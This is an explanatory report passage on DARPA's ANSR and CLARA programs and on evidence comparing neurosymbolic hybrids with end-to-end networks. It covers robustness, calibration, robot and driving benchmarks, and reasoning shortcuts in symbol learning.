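DARPA planned to get the technology to users through TAK, a family of map-sharing applications that soldiers, police and emergency services use to see one another's positions. Keno and colleagues describe a bridge from ROS 2, the messaging software that connects the drone's components, to the tak.gov platform. When the drone identified a red SUV, the car would appear on the map soldiers already use.

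This is practical because soldiers don't have to learn a new application, but it also makes false reports more serious. If 40% of the markers were wrong, as in NEUSIS's final reports, a soldier who saw five could expect two to be wrong, with no way of telling which. The bridge would therefore need to pass on the system's confidence and the evidence behind each report, as well as the car's position.

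Vanderbilt University doesn't mention any flights in its account of the small drone it is building. Both published search systems receive a map and exact positions from the simulator, and at least some of that information will be unavailable on the first real flights.

As of December 2026, there seem to be no public scores from a Phase 2 evaluation and no public account of a real drone flight under ANSR. The Applied Physics Laboratory doesn't appear to have published its attacks on the teams' assurance claims or a measurement of any system's assured region. There is no clear public record of which teams continued after Phase 1, or of anyone using the technology through TAK.

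The government must have some of this information, because DARPA required the teams to submit monthly and quarterly progress reports, a final report after each phase, and source code with documentation. It also encouraged them to open-source their work. For now, outsiders have to rely mainly on the teams' tests of their own systems, and those tests cover search performance much better than assurance.

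### CLARA and the move back to theory

DARPA's newer program, CLARA, continues ANSR's central idea. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the common industry practice of tacking reasoning components onto a language model, because it provides only limited assurance. The program instead aims to integrate automated reasoning tightly with machine learning. DARPA asked ANSR's teams for something similar in 2022, but both of their published search systems are still mostly modular.

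CLARA is a separate program from the drone work, not its second phase. Its manager, Grosof, runs it from a different office, the Defense Sciences Office, and describes it as exploratory work on new foundations. The Pentagon classes it as basic research, while ANSR's money probably came from a budget line for applied research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists military planning, medical decisions for patients with several conditions, and supply chains as possible applications. Bidders had until 17 April 2026 to apply.

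The program has two phases. In the first, teams are to develop the theory and compare early systems with the best existing ones. In the second, they are to extend the approach to more kinds of AI. DARPA ties payments to milestones and plans hackathons to test whether different teams' components work together. Medical applications, for example, avoid some of the drone's hardest problems. A hospital record already states a patient's diagnosis in words, so the reasoning component doesn't have to depend on a network that reads camera images.

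CLARA also requires systems to be explainable to people. One bidder asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show this, or whether teams should plan to seek ethics approval for human studies. DARPA replied that only the program's independent evaluators should expect to need it. The teams can therefore develop their explanations without testing them on people, despite the poor results in Siu and colleagues' study.

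## Do hybrid systems beat plain networks in controlled comparisons?

Neither of ANSR's published search systems was tested against an end-to-end network, so evidence on whether hybrids do better has to come from other research. The most informative studies keep the task, the data and the perception network the same and change only the reasoning method.

At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Richards and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, with internal research money and no ANSR funding. They built each system twice around the same type of image or sound network. In the plain version, neural layers produce the final answer. In the hybrid, the network outputs symbols, and a program in Scallop, the probabilistic rule language, derives the answer from them.

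### What Richards and colleagues measured

Besides accuracy, they compared the systems on four measures:

- Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a system gives 80 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 20 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average, called the expected calibration error, is 12 points. The maximum calibration error is the worst gap, 15 points.
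- Corruption loss is the share of its accuracy that a system loses when the input contains fog, blur or similar damage. If accuracy falls from a to b, the loss is (a − b)/a.
- Attack loss uses the same formula for inputs that an attacker has altered. The attacker knows the network and the rules, and may change each input only slightly.
- The parity gap is the difference in accuracy between users from groups that are well represented in the training data and users from other groups.

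Richards and colleagues also discuss interpretability, but they don't measure it. They count a system as more interpretable if it has intermediate symbols and a trace of its reasoning, so the hybrids are more interpretable by definition.

The table gives their main results in percent. Each cell shows the plain network's result, then the hybrid's with k = 3, which means that Scallop keeps the three most probable proofs of each answer. Attack strength varies by task, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

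| Task | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Corruption loss | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 digits | 98.4 / 98.6 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 37.8 / 20.0 | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| Add 3 digits | 97.5 / 97.8 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 48.3 / 35.3 | 18.1 / 6.6 |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 34.5 / 3.0 | 58.4 / 47.9 | 99.1 / 10.4 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5 / 98.1 | 2.1 / 1.7 | 27.8 / 14.5 | 31.4 / 9.0 |
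| CIFAR-10 photos | 77.2 / 71.3 | 12.7 / 16.4 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 97.2 / 94.3 |
| Leaves | 86.3 / 81.8 | 6.6 / 7.5 | 30.2 / 29.7 | 60.0 / 70.5 |
| Pathfinder (are two dots connected?) | 72.6 / 73.4 | 3.6 / 3.8 | Not reported | 71.3 / 99.0 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 4.7 / 8.4 | Not reported | 66.4 / 86.9 |

### Arithmetic that the network didn't have to learn

The hybrid's largest advantage is in adding five digits. The plain network has to learn 46 possible sums from examples, and some sums are very rare. Five random digits add up to 22 about 6% of the time but to zero only once in 100,000. The hybrid only has to recognise ten digits, because its program already contains the rule for addition. The result shows the value of giving a system a correct rule, but it is an uneven test of robustness because the plain network had barely learned the task.

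The counting task is a fairer comparison because both systems are almost equally accurate without an attack. Under attack, the plain network's accuracy falls from 97.5% to 67%, a relative loss of 31.4%, while the hybrid's falls only to 89%. With two digits instead of five, the relative losses are 5.4% for the plain network and 3.2% for the hybrid, so the gap widens with more digits. Richards and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a robust version of the counting operation.

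Another possible explanation is that the attack works less well on Scallop. The attack follows gradients, as training does, and a Scallop program that keeps three proofs passes on only some of those gradients. However, the same kind of attack did more damage to the hybrids than to the plain networks on the leaf and speech tasks, so Scallop doesn't block it in general.

The hybrids did less well on maximum calibration error. On five-digit sums with k = 3, the hybrid's largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 72 points, compared with 60 for the plain network. Richards and colleagues say this is because the hybrid's probabilities for all possible answers don't add up to one. An operator who told a drone to report only cars above 90% confidence would therefore need to check calibration near that threshold, even if the average error was low.

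### Photos, leaves and speech

For CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photos, the hybrid's network predicts 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal", and a table of facts maps them to one of ten classes. The hybrid was 6 points less accurate than the plain network and worse calibrated. Both lost nearly all their accuracy under attack.

The table of facts likely caused trouble because it distinguishes deer from horses only by their antlers, so a photo of a doe fits the description of a horse. It distinguishes cats from dogs only by their retractable claws, which a tiny photo rarely shows. The plain network did not have this problem, but its accuracy of 77% is far below what well-trained networks reach on these photos.

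The leaf task uses visible attributes (shape, edge and texture) and has only 40 images per class. Even so, the plain network was slightly more accurate and lost less accuracy under attack. The hybrid with k = 5 was marginally more accurate on damaged images (61.6% versus 60.2%).

For speech, the hybrid identifies up to six phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and its program matches them to one of 13 words. With k = 20, it was slightly more accurate than the plain network (87.3% compared with 86.2%) and had a smaller parity gap (2.6 points compared with 6.5). But with k = 3 the parity gap was 11.2 points, and attacks degraded every hybrid more than the plain network. The hybrids and the plain network also used different training objectives, so the rules may not account for all the differences.

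In Pathfinder, the systems decide whether a path connects two dots in an image. The hybrid was supposed to find the dots and the path segments, but it instead switched a single dot on or off in the same part of every image to signal its answer. Its accuracy matched the plain network's, but an attack eliminated almost all of that accuracy. Richards and colleagues found the shortcut by plotting the symbols. The plain network may use a shortcut too, but it has no symbols that would reveal one.

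### Reasoning depth and scarce data

Richards and colleagues also trained hybrids with different values of k and found no consistent effect on robustness. Lowering k to 1 after training barely changed most results. A small k may therefore be good enough, but these tasks rarely depend on many weak pieces of evidence, whereas a drone's decision about whether a street is clear might.

Hybrids have a reputation for needing little training data. The next table shows the systems' accuracy in percent after training on only part of the data, again with the plain network first.

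| Task | 5% of the data | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 digits | 17.8 / 91.7 | 27.9 / 94.5 | 93.1 / 96.4 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 3 digits | 93.0 / 95.0 | 96.0 / 96.8 | 97.8 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 41.1 / 30.1 | 50.1 / 41.5 | 58.8 / 51.6 |
| Spoken words | 44.6 / 42.1 | 57.9 / 55.8 | 75.6 / 74.8 |

The hybrid needed much less data only for addition, where some answers are rare and the program supplies the rule that connects them to the common ones. On photos, the hybrid needed more data than the plain network. A drone's rules about where people park are more like the table of animal facts than like arithmetic, so ANSR's hybrids won't necessarily learn from less data.

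### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark to a few training images and changes their labels, so that the trained system makes a chosen mistake whenever the mark appears. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepProbLog hybrids with plain networks on four reasoning tasks, using the same image encoder, data and training process for both.

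The hybrids were more robust on average, but the benefit depended on whether the rules allowed the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose a hybrid adds a pictured digit to a second digit that the attacker can't change. If the second digit is 3 and the attacker wants the answer 15, the network would have to read the picture as 12, which isn't a digit. If the attacker wants 9, the network only has to read the picture as 6. Corallo and colleagues found that the rules gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

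If an opponent tries to make a search drone mistake a red SUV for a blue van, symbolic rules are unlikely to catch the error, because every plausible rule permits the wrong answer.

Similar trade-offs appear in language tasks. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compared LINC, a hybrid that uses a logic solver, with language models that reason in words. When the researchers altered the problems without changing their logic, LINC's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while most of the purely neural methods lost more than 10%. But the neural methods generally still scored higher on both the original and the altered problems.

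### Stacking blocks

Robot studies resemble the drone's problem more closely because one bad action can ruin every later step. They usually compare hybrid systems with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a Tufts University study, compares the VLA π0 with a hybrid system. A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The hybrid uses a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small learned controllers to carry them out. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received each step of a perfect plan.

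| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Solve the puzzle with 3 blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Solve it with 4 blocks, unseen in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy (kilowatt-hours) | 0.24 | 19 | 18 |
| Energy per 3-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The two systems didn't receive the same information. π0 trained on 300 recordings, half of them complete games. The hybrid trained on only 50 recordings of single stacking moves, but it also received labelled transitions between states, a separate detector trained to locate the blocks, and the puzzle's goal in symbolic form. It inferred the rules from the transitions.

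Better planning explains less of the three-block result than the headline figures suggest. If each of the puzzle's seven moves succeeds independently at the single-move rate, the hybrid should finish 0.99^7 = 93% of games, π0 alone 0.87^7 = 38%, and π0 with a perfect plan 0.596^7 = 3%. These estimates are close to the measured rates, so most of the gap could come from how reliably each system picks up and places a block. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements. With four blocks, the symbolic planner clearly helps, because π0 alone repeated the opening of the three-block game, though π0 failed there even when given the correct instructions.

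The baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Duggan and colleagues trained it with a default setting meant for a different format of movement data. They report that turning the setting off didn't change the overall pattern, but all their published π0 figures come from runs with it on.

Hybrids also did better in other robot studies, but by smaller margins. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that a VLA with an explicit plan succeeded in 60 of 100 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 40 of 100 for an ordinary VLA. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 14 points.

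*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines ready-made vision models with a planner that needs no robot training data. On average, it succeeded more often and finished sooner than a vision-language-action (VLA) model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. An outside team ran some of the real-robot tests, which reduces the risk that the developers favoured their own system. The planner observes the scene only once, and the robot then moves without checking again. Most failures came from unstable grasps. Shen and colleagues could trace failures to particular modules, which is harder with a single network.

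### The same start state for both sides

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to giving both systems the same information. Its simulated household robot does chores such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher. In the hybrid, a vision-language model first explores and records facts, such as "the wineglass is on the kitchen table". A language model then writes a plan while a symbolic model of the household blocks any action whose conditions don't hold, such as putting the glass into a closed dishwasher. A search procedure compares the remaining plans.

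With a 27-billion-parameter model, the hybrid completed 99.0% of tasks in VirtualHome and 95.5% in the harder ALFWorld. The same model completed 62.5% and 26.9% when it chose each action directly from the camera image. But the direct version didn't have the hybrid's symbolic model of what each action requires and changes.

A second test removed part of this imbalance. Every version started from the same recorded facts and the same written description of the actions, including their conditions:

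| How the 27-billion-parameter model planned | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan directly | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Reasoned at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Impossible actions blocked | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search, without blocking | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Search and blocking | 99.0% | 95.5% |

This comparison is the strongest evidence here that explicit reasoning helps, because telling the model the rules in words did not have the same effect as enforcing them. Even the search without blocking is partly symbolic, since it scores plans with standard planning formulas. The comparison leaves out an ordinary planner with no language model, which might have solved many of the tasks from the same facts.

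Larger models narrow the gap on the easier tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting directly, completed 87% of VirtualHome tasks when it reasoned at length, which was not statistically significantly different from the smallest hybrid's 94.5%. In ALFWorld it completed 55%, compared with 90.3% for that hybrid. Stronger general models have appeared since.

The hybrid also needed fewer images, about four or five per task to Gemini's 11 to 23. Most of its remaining failures happened while it gathered facts, for example when it overlooked a fork on a table. Albinhassan and colleagues can guarantee an executable plan only if the recorded facts and the symbolic model are correct.

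### Adding five rules to a driving network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) left a trained driving network, TFv6, unchanged and checked its commands against five hand-written rules. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

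For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, v = √(2ad), where a is the braking rate and d the distance to the stop line. With a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and 10 metres to the line, v is 10 metres per second. The guard restricts the throttle as the car approaches that speed and brakes if it goes faster.

In simulated hazards with unfamiliar objects, the guard raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share with a fixed-object collision fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. However, driving was slower, and more routes ran out of time. In familiar scenes, the guard lowered the success rate slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another simulated test, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

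The guard uses the same sensors as the network but adds the rules. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between set-ups could have affected the result. The guard monitors an already trained network at runtime, so its success is stronger evidence for explicit rules than for ANSR's plan to train networks and rules together.

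A hybrid can beat its chosen baseline and still perform far worse than the best networks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) reports that its hybrid had a success rate of 21.8% on Bench2Drive, outperforming two learned systems. TFv6 without any guard reached 99.0% on the same benchmark. Differences in sensors and training may explain much of that gap, but a buyer who saw only the first comparison would choose the wrong system.

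### Nobody seems to have measured assurance effort

In an assurance case, an engineer could use these experiments as evidence about robustness, calibration and the need for data. The experiments don't show how much work the rest of the case would take, or how well it would stand up to a reviewer. Chiatti and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a system always reach a target from a given set of starting conditions. A 95% success rate doesn't prove that a system meets this requirement, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily make the proof easier.

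As of December 2026, no published study seems to measure the effort of assuring a hybrid and a comparable end-to-end network against the same requirements. The verification timings by Manginas and colleagues and by Kohler and colleagues come closest, but neither group timed a hybrid against a plain network.

Evaluators could test this directly by giving two equally experienced teams the same drone mission and the same rule about the hospital's keep-out zone. One team would build a hybrid system and the other an end-to-end network with a monitor. The evaluators would record the hours each team spent, including the time to write and check the rules, and the size of the region in which each team could support its safety claim. A red team would then try to refute both claims. The evaluators would need several pairs of teams, since one unusually good engineer could affect the results more than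 the choice of design.

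## How can a system with correct rules still fail?

In Richards and colleagues' Pathfinder test, the hybrid was easier to attack than the plain network. It got its answers from symbols that didn't mean what its rules assumed, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This can happen even when every rule and training label is correct.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of failure with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data pair each camera image with the right decision, stop or go, but don't state which images contain pedestrians or red lights. If the network learns to confuse the two, its decisions are still right because both lead to "stop", so training doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may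 pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving.

| On the road | Network's report | Car | Ambulance | Right decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
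| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car makes the right decision in all four cases. The ambulance, whose rule is also correct, waits at an empty crossing and drives at the pedestrian.

### When do the rules allow a shortcut?

Let g be the true facts about a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let α(g) be the facts that the network reports, and β the rules that turn facts into a decision. The network has a shortcut if

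β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

For the car, three of the four combinations of facts lead to "stop". The network can report any of these three when it sees any one of them, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. More training images wouldn't help, because all 27 would still give the right decision on every image. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that, in general, a decision that follows from M combinations multiplies the count by M^M. Ten combinations multiply it by 10 billion.

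*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the problem can arise in any hybrid whose rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong symbols and whose training rewards only the answer. A network can satisfy some rules without recognising anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives the example of "if P then Q", which a network can satisfy by always outputting "not P". A drone trained mainly to obey "if a person is near, keep away" could comply by never reporting that a person is near.

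Engineers can search for shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic program to list every assignment of meanings that fits the rules. In one example, a network's four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules require only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments fit these rules. If a person supplies the meaning of the first output, two remain, and supplying the meaning of the second leaves only one.

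Takemura and colleagues use a rule about three symbols in a cycle to show that checking for swapped pairs isn't enough. Similarly, suppose the only rule for a traffic light is that its colours go from green to amber to red and back to green. Swapping two colours would break the rule, but a network could call green "amber", amber "red" and red "green" without violating it. A full search finds such cases, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules.

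### How often do networks take shortcuts?

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid on data that covered every combination of symbols, and kept 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All the models had learned a shortcut when the task was to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, and 83% to 100% had when the task was to add two handwritten digits. The rate fell to zero in both tasks when the network had to process each bit or digit separately.

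Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In a version called MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair are both even or both odd. A network can swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. The hybrids' F1 scores were 85 to 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits.

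The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The hybrid scored 71 on actions but only 39 on concepts. Adding concept labels to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68. A network trained on concept labels alone also scored only about 60 on concepts. Shortcuts therefore explain perhaps a third of the points missing from the hybrid's original concept score, and difficult images and poor labels probably explain much of the rest.

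These rates come from benchmarks, and Marconato and colleagues concede in their overview that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications. The risk depends largely on whether the network is trained with labels for its symbols. NEUSIS, the Monash search drone, has separate classifiers for a car's type and colour, presumably trained on labelled pictures, so its rules have little chance to distort what those symbols mean. The joint training that DARPA wanted is riskier if only the final answers have labels.

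### What the remedies cost in labels

Most remedies reduce the number of assignments that fit. For the car, one can count how many of the 26 shortcuts survive each one, assuming that training works perfectly and the data include all four combinations:

| Remedy | Extra labels | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| Make the network redraw the scene from its symbols | None | 5 |
| Also train on the ambulance's decisions | One decision per image | 3 |
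| Label the pedestrians | One label per image | 3 |
| Label pedestrians and red lights | Two labels per image | 0 |
| Use separate detectors that see only people or only lights | None for the symbols, but something must isolate the objects | 0 |

Reconstruction, which makes the network redraw each scene from its symbols, prevents it from giving two different scenes the same description. The network can still swap symbols, because a pedestrian can be redrawn just as well from the symbol "red light". Reconstruction is also impractical for complex street scenes.

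After training with the ambulance's decisions or pedestrian labels, the remaining shortcuts misreport the light only when a pedestrian is present. These errors are harmless for both vehicles but might not be under a third rule. In Marconato and colleagues' test of training on several tasks, hybrids that learned only to add pairs of digits scored zero on recognising the digits, while those that learned both to add and to multiply scored at least 98. The second task required another answer for each example but no labels for the digits. Other tasks, such as learning which digit is larger, can leave some shortcuts in place.

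Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case the labels have to cover every combination of them. The driving data has 21 concepts, which can combine in 2^21, or about 2 million, ways.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. A network maps each image to a point, and the average of the points for a concept's labelled images is that concept's "prototype". The probability that a new image shows a given concept is proportional to e^(−distance²), where the distance is measured from the image's point to the concept's prototype. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "4" and 3 to the one for "9", and all other prototypes are far away, the network gives "4" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. Training can still move the points to satisfy the rules, but the labelled examples keep each concept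 tied to its intended meaning.

They tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd with four kinds of hybrid, three of which they also used to compare prototypes with other remedies. DeepProbLog derives its answer from the rules, Semantic Loss only penalises a network during training for breaking them, and Logic Tensor Networks work with degrees of truth. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for recognising digits.

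| Remedy | Digit labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | None | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward for using all symbols equally | None | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for two digits | Every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Previous three combined | Every 4 and 9 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Pretraining on labelled images and altered copies | One image per digit | 55 | 42 | 39 |
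| Prototypes | One image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Prototypes worked much better than pretraining, and this comparison is the most informative because both methods started from the same ten labelled images.

The result did not carry over to real driving images. With 126 labelled images, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA from 8 to 16. Scores varied by about 15 points between runs, so the gain may be noise. The network merged fewer concepts, but most of the distinctions it drew were wrong. The baseline of 8 is far below the 39 in the 2023 study, which suggests that the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

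Prototypes also depend on having a labelled image of every concept. In a task with three shapes and three colours, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 42 when two had none. A drone's developers might not have a picture of every vehicle an opponent could use.

### Symbols that show their ambiguity

If the labels don't determine what a symbol means, the system can at least report that the symbol is ambiguous. For a lone pedestrian, the car's network should assign a 50% probability each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". The car must stop in either case, so the uncertainty about the symbols doesn't make the decision uncertain.

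Many hybrids can't express this because they treat the symbols as independent to save computation. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have an independent probability of 50%, the chance of neither is 25%, and the probability of "stop" drops to 75%. Training pushes that probability back up, which requires making the network certain of at least one symbol. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), such a model commits to one reading with no evidence to prefer it.

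The bears method gets around this by training five to ten networks and rewarding them for finding different readings. If some report a pedestrian and others a red light, their average is uncertain, but they all give the same output for green lights. NeSyDM, published in 2026, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the symbols step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, it matches or outperforms bears on calibration and on recognising concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

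Neither method needs concept labels, but both need more computation, and neither removes the shortcut. The ambulance still couldn't tell a pedestrian from a red light, but it could detect its uncertainty and stop. Engineers can also label the most uncertain symbols first, which takes fewer labels than choosing images at random. But if all the networks in an ensemble learn the same shortcut, they will all give the symbols the same wrong meaning.

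### A hazard that no rule mentions

Even if every symbol has the right meaning, the rules may leave something out. Suppose a tree has fallen across the road, but the car's rule covers only pedestrians and red lights. The car drives into the tree, even though every step in its trace ("no pedestrian, no red light, go") is valid.

Omitting fallen trees from the rule can also train the network to misidentify what it sees, if the training data include drivers who stopped for them. The rule requires a pedestrian or a red light for "stop," so the network can match those examples only by reporting one that isn't there. Most of the theory about shortcuts doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the listed concepts are enough to determine the right answer.

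An omission of this kind contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the car's safety operator, who was looking at her phone. But it also found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

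Verification doesn't reveal such a gap by itself. BehaVerify found the fault in a drone's response to a critical battery only after its developers had added a requirement about the battery. A catch-all rule, such as "stop unless the road is clear", covers fallen trees without naming them, but a network then has to learn what "clear" looks like, so the engineers must again rely on examples.

An end-to-end network has an advantage here because it can learn from human drivers to stop for a tree even if no engineer thought of trees. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard keeps this advantage because it adds five rules to a trained network without requiring everything the network has learned to be expressed in the rules' terms.

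### A yes or no in place of a probability

Information can also be lost when software converts the network's probabilities into yes-or-no inputs for the rules. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of a pedestrian and, independently, a 30% chance of a red light. With a 50% threshold, both become "no" and the car drives on, even though the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%.

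Choosing the most probable combination has the same effect. "Neither" is the most probable single combination at 42%, but the three combinations that require a stop add up to 58%. Logic Tensor Networks pick the most probable combination before they apply the rules.

A fixed threshold also contains an implicit judgement about how much worse one error is than another. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A planner that receives only "no pedestrian" can't distinguish a probability of 0.05%, at which the car should continue, from one of 40%, at which it should stop.

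The Tempe crash shows how much information a system can lose by relying on hard categories. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, discarding several seconds of evidence that something was moving across the road.

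Passing probabilities to the rules avoids this loss, but it takes more computation and requires well-calibrated probabilities. It also doesn't correct a shortcut in which the network assigns 99% probability to the wrong symbol.

### Can an auditor find the error?

Defenders of hybrids reply that an auditor can at least see these mistakes in a hybrid, but not in an end-to-end network, and some evidence supports this. Richards and colleagues found the Pathfinder shortcut by plotting the symbols. In Stein and colleagues' study, human judges rejected many of the hybrid's descriptions of leaves after comparing them with the photographs. In Tempe, investigators could reconstruct how the software had categorised Herzberg from moment to moment, although only after her death.

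In the first two cases, people compared the symbols with the images. Reading the trace alone would not reveal the error. When the confused car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is "red light, therefore stop", which looks fine to anyone who can't see the road. The network's confidence doesn't reveal the error either, because hybrids tend to be very confident about symbols they have learned wrongly. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true would still succeed despite the confusion.

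Automatic checks have similar limits. Measuring the accuracy of the symbols requires labelled images, which most of these hybrids were trained without. A test for merged concepts also needs labelled images, and it misses two concepts that have been completely swapped. Comparing several separately trained networks requires no labels, but their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

Auditing still takes far fewer labels than training. If the network always confuses pedestrians with red lights, a single image of a pedestrian on an empty road exposes the error. If it goes wrong in only 1% of scenes with pedestrians, an auditor needs about 300 of those scenes, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. The sample must also include the unusual conditions in which the error occurs. If the network has only swapped two concepts, engineers can easily fix the error by renaming the symbols.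 If it has merged them into one, renaming can't separate them, and the engineers have to retrain the network.

With the same labelled images, an engineer could also examine an end-to-end network by training a small classifier to predict "pedestrian" from its internal values. Even if the classifier showed that the network contains this information, the steering might not depend on it. In a hybrid whose rules alone determine the decision, the engineer knows how each symbol affects the outcome and can identify which decisions a wrong "pedestrian" symbol could spoil.
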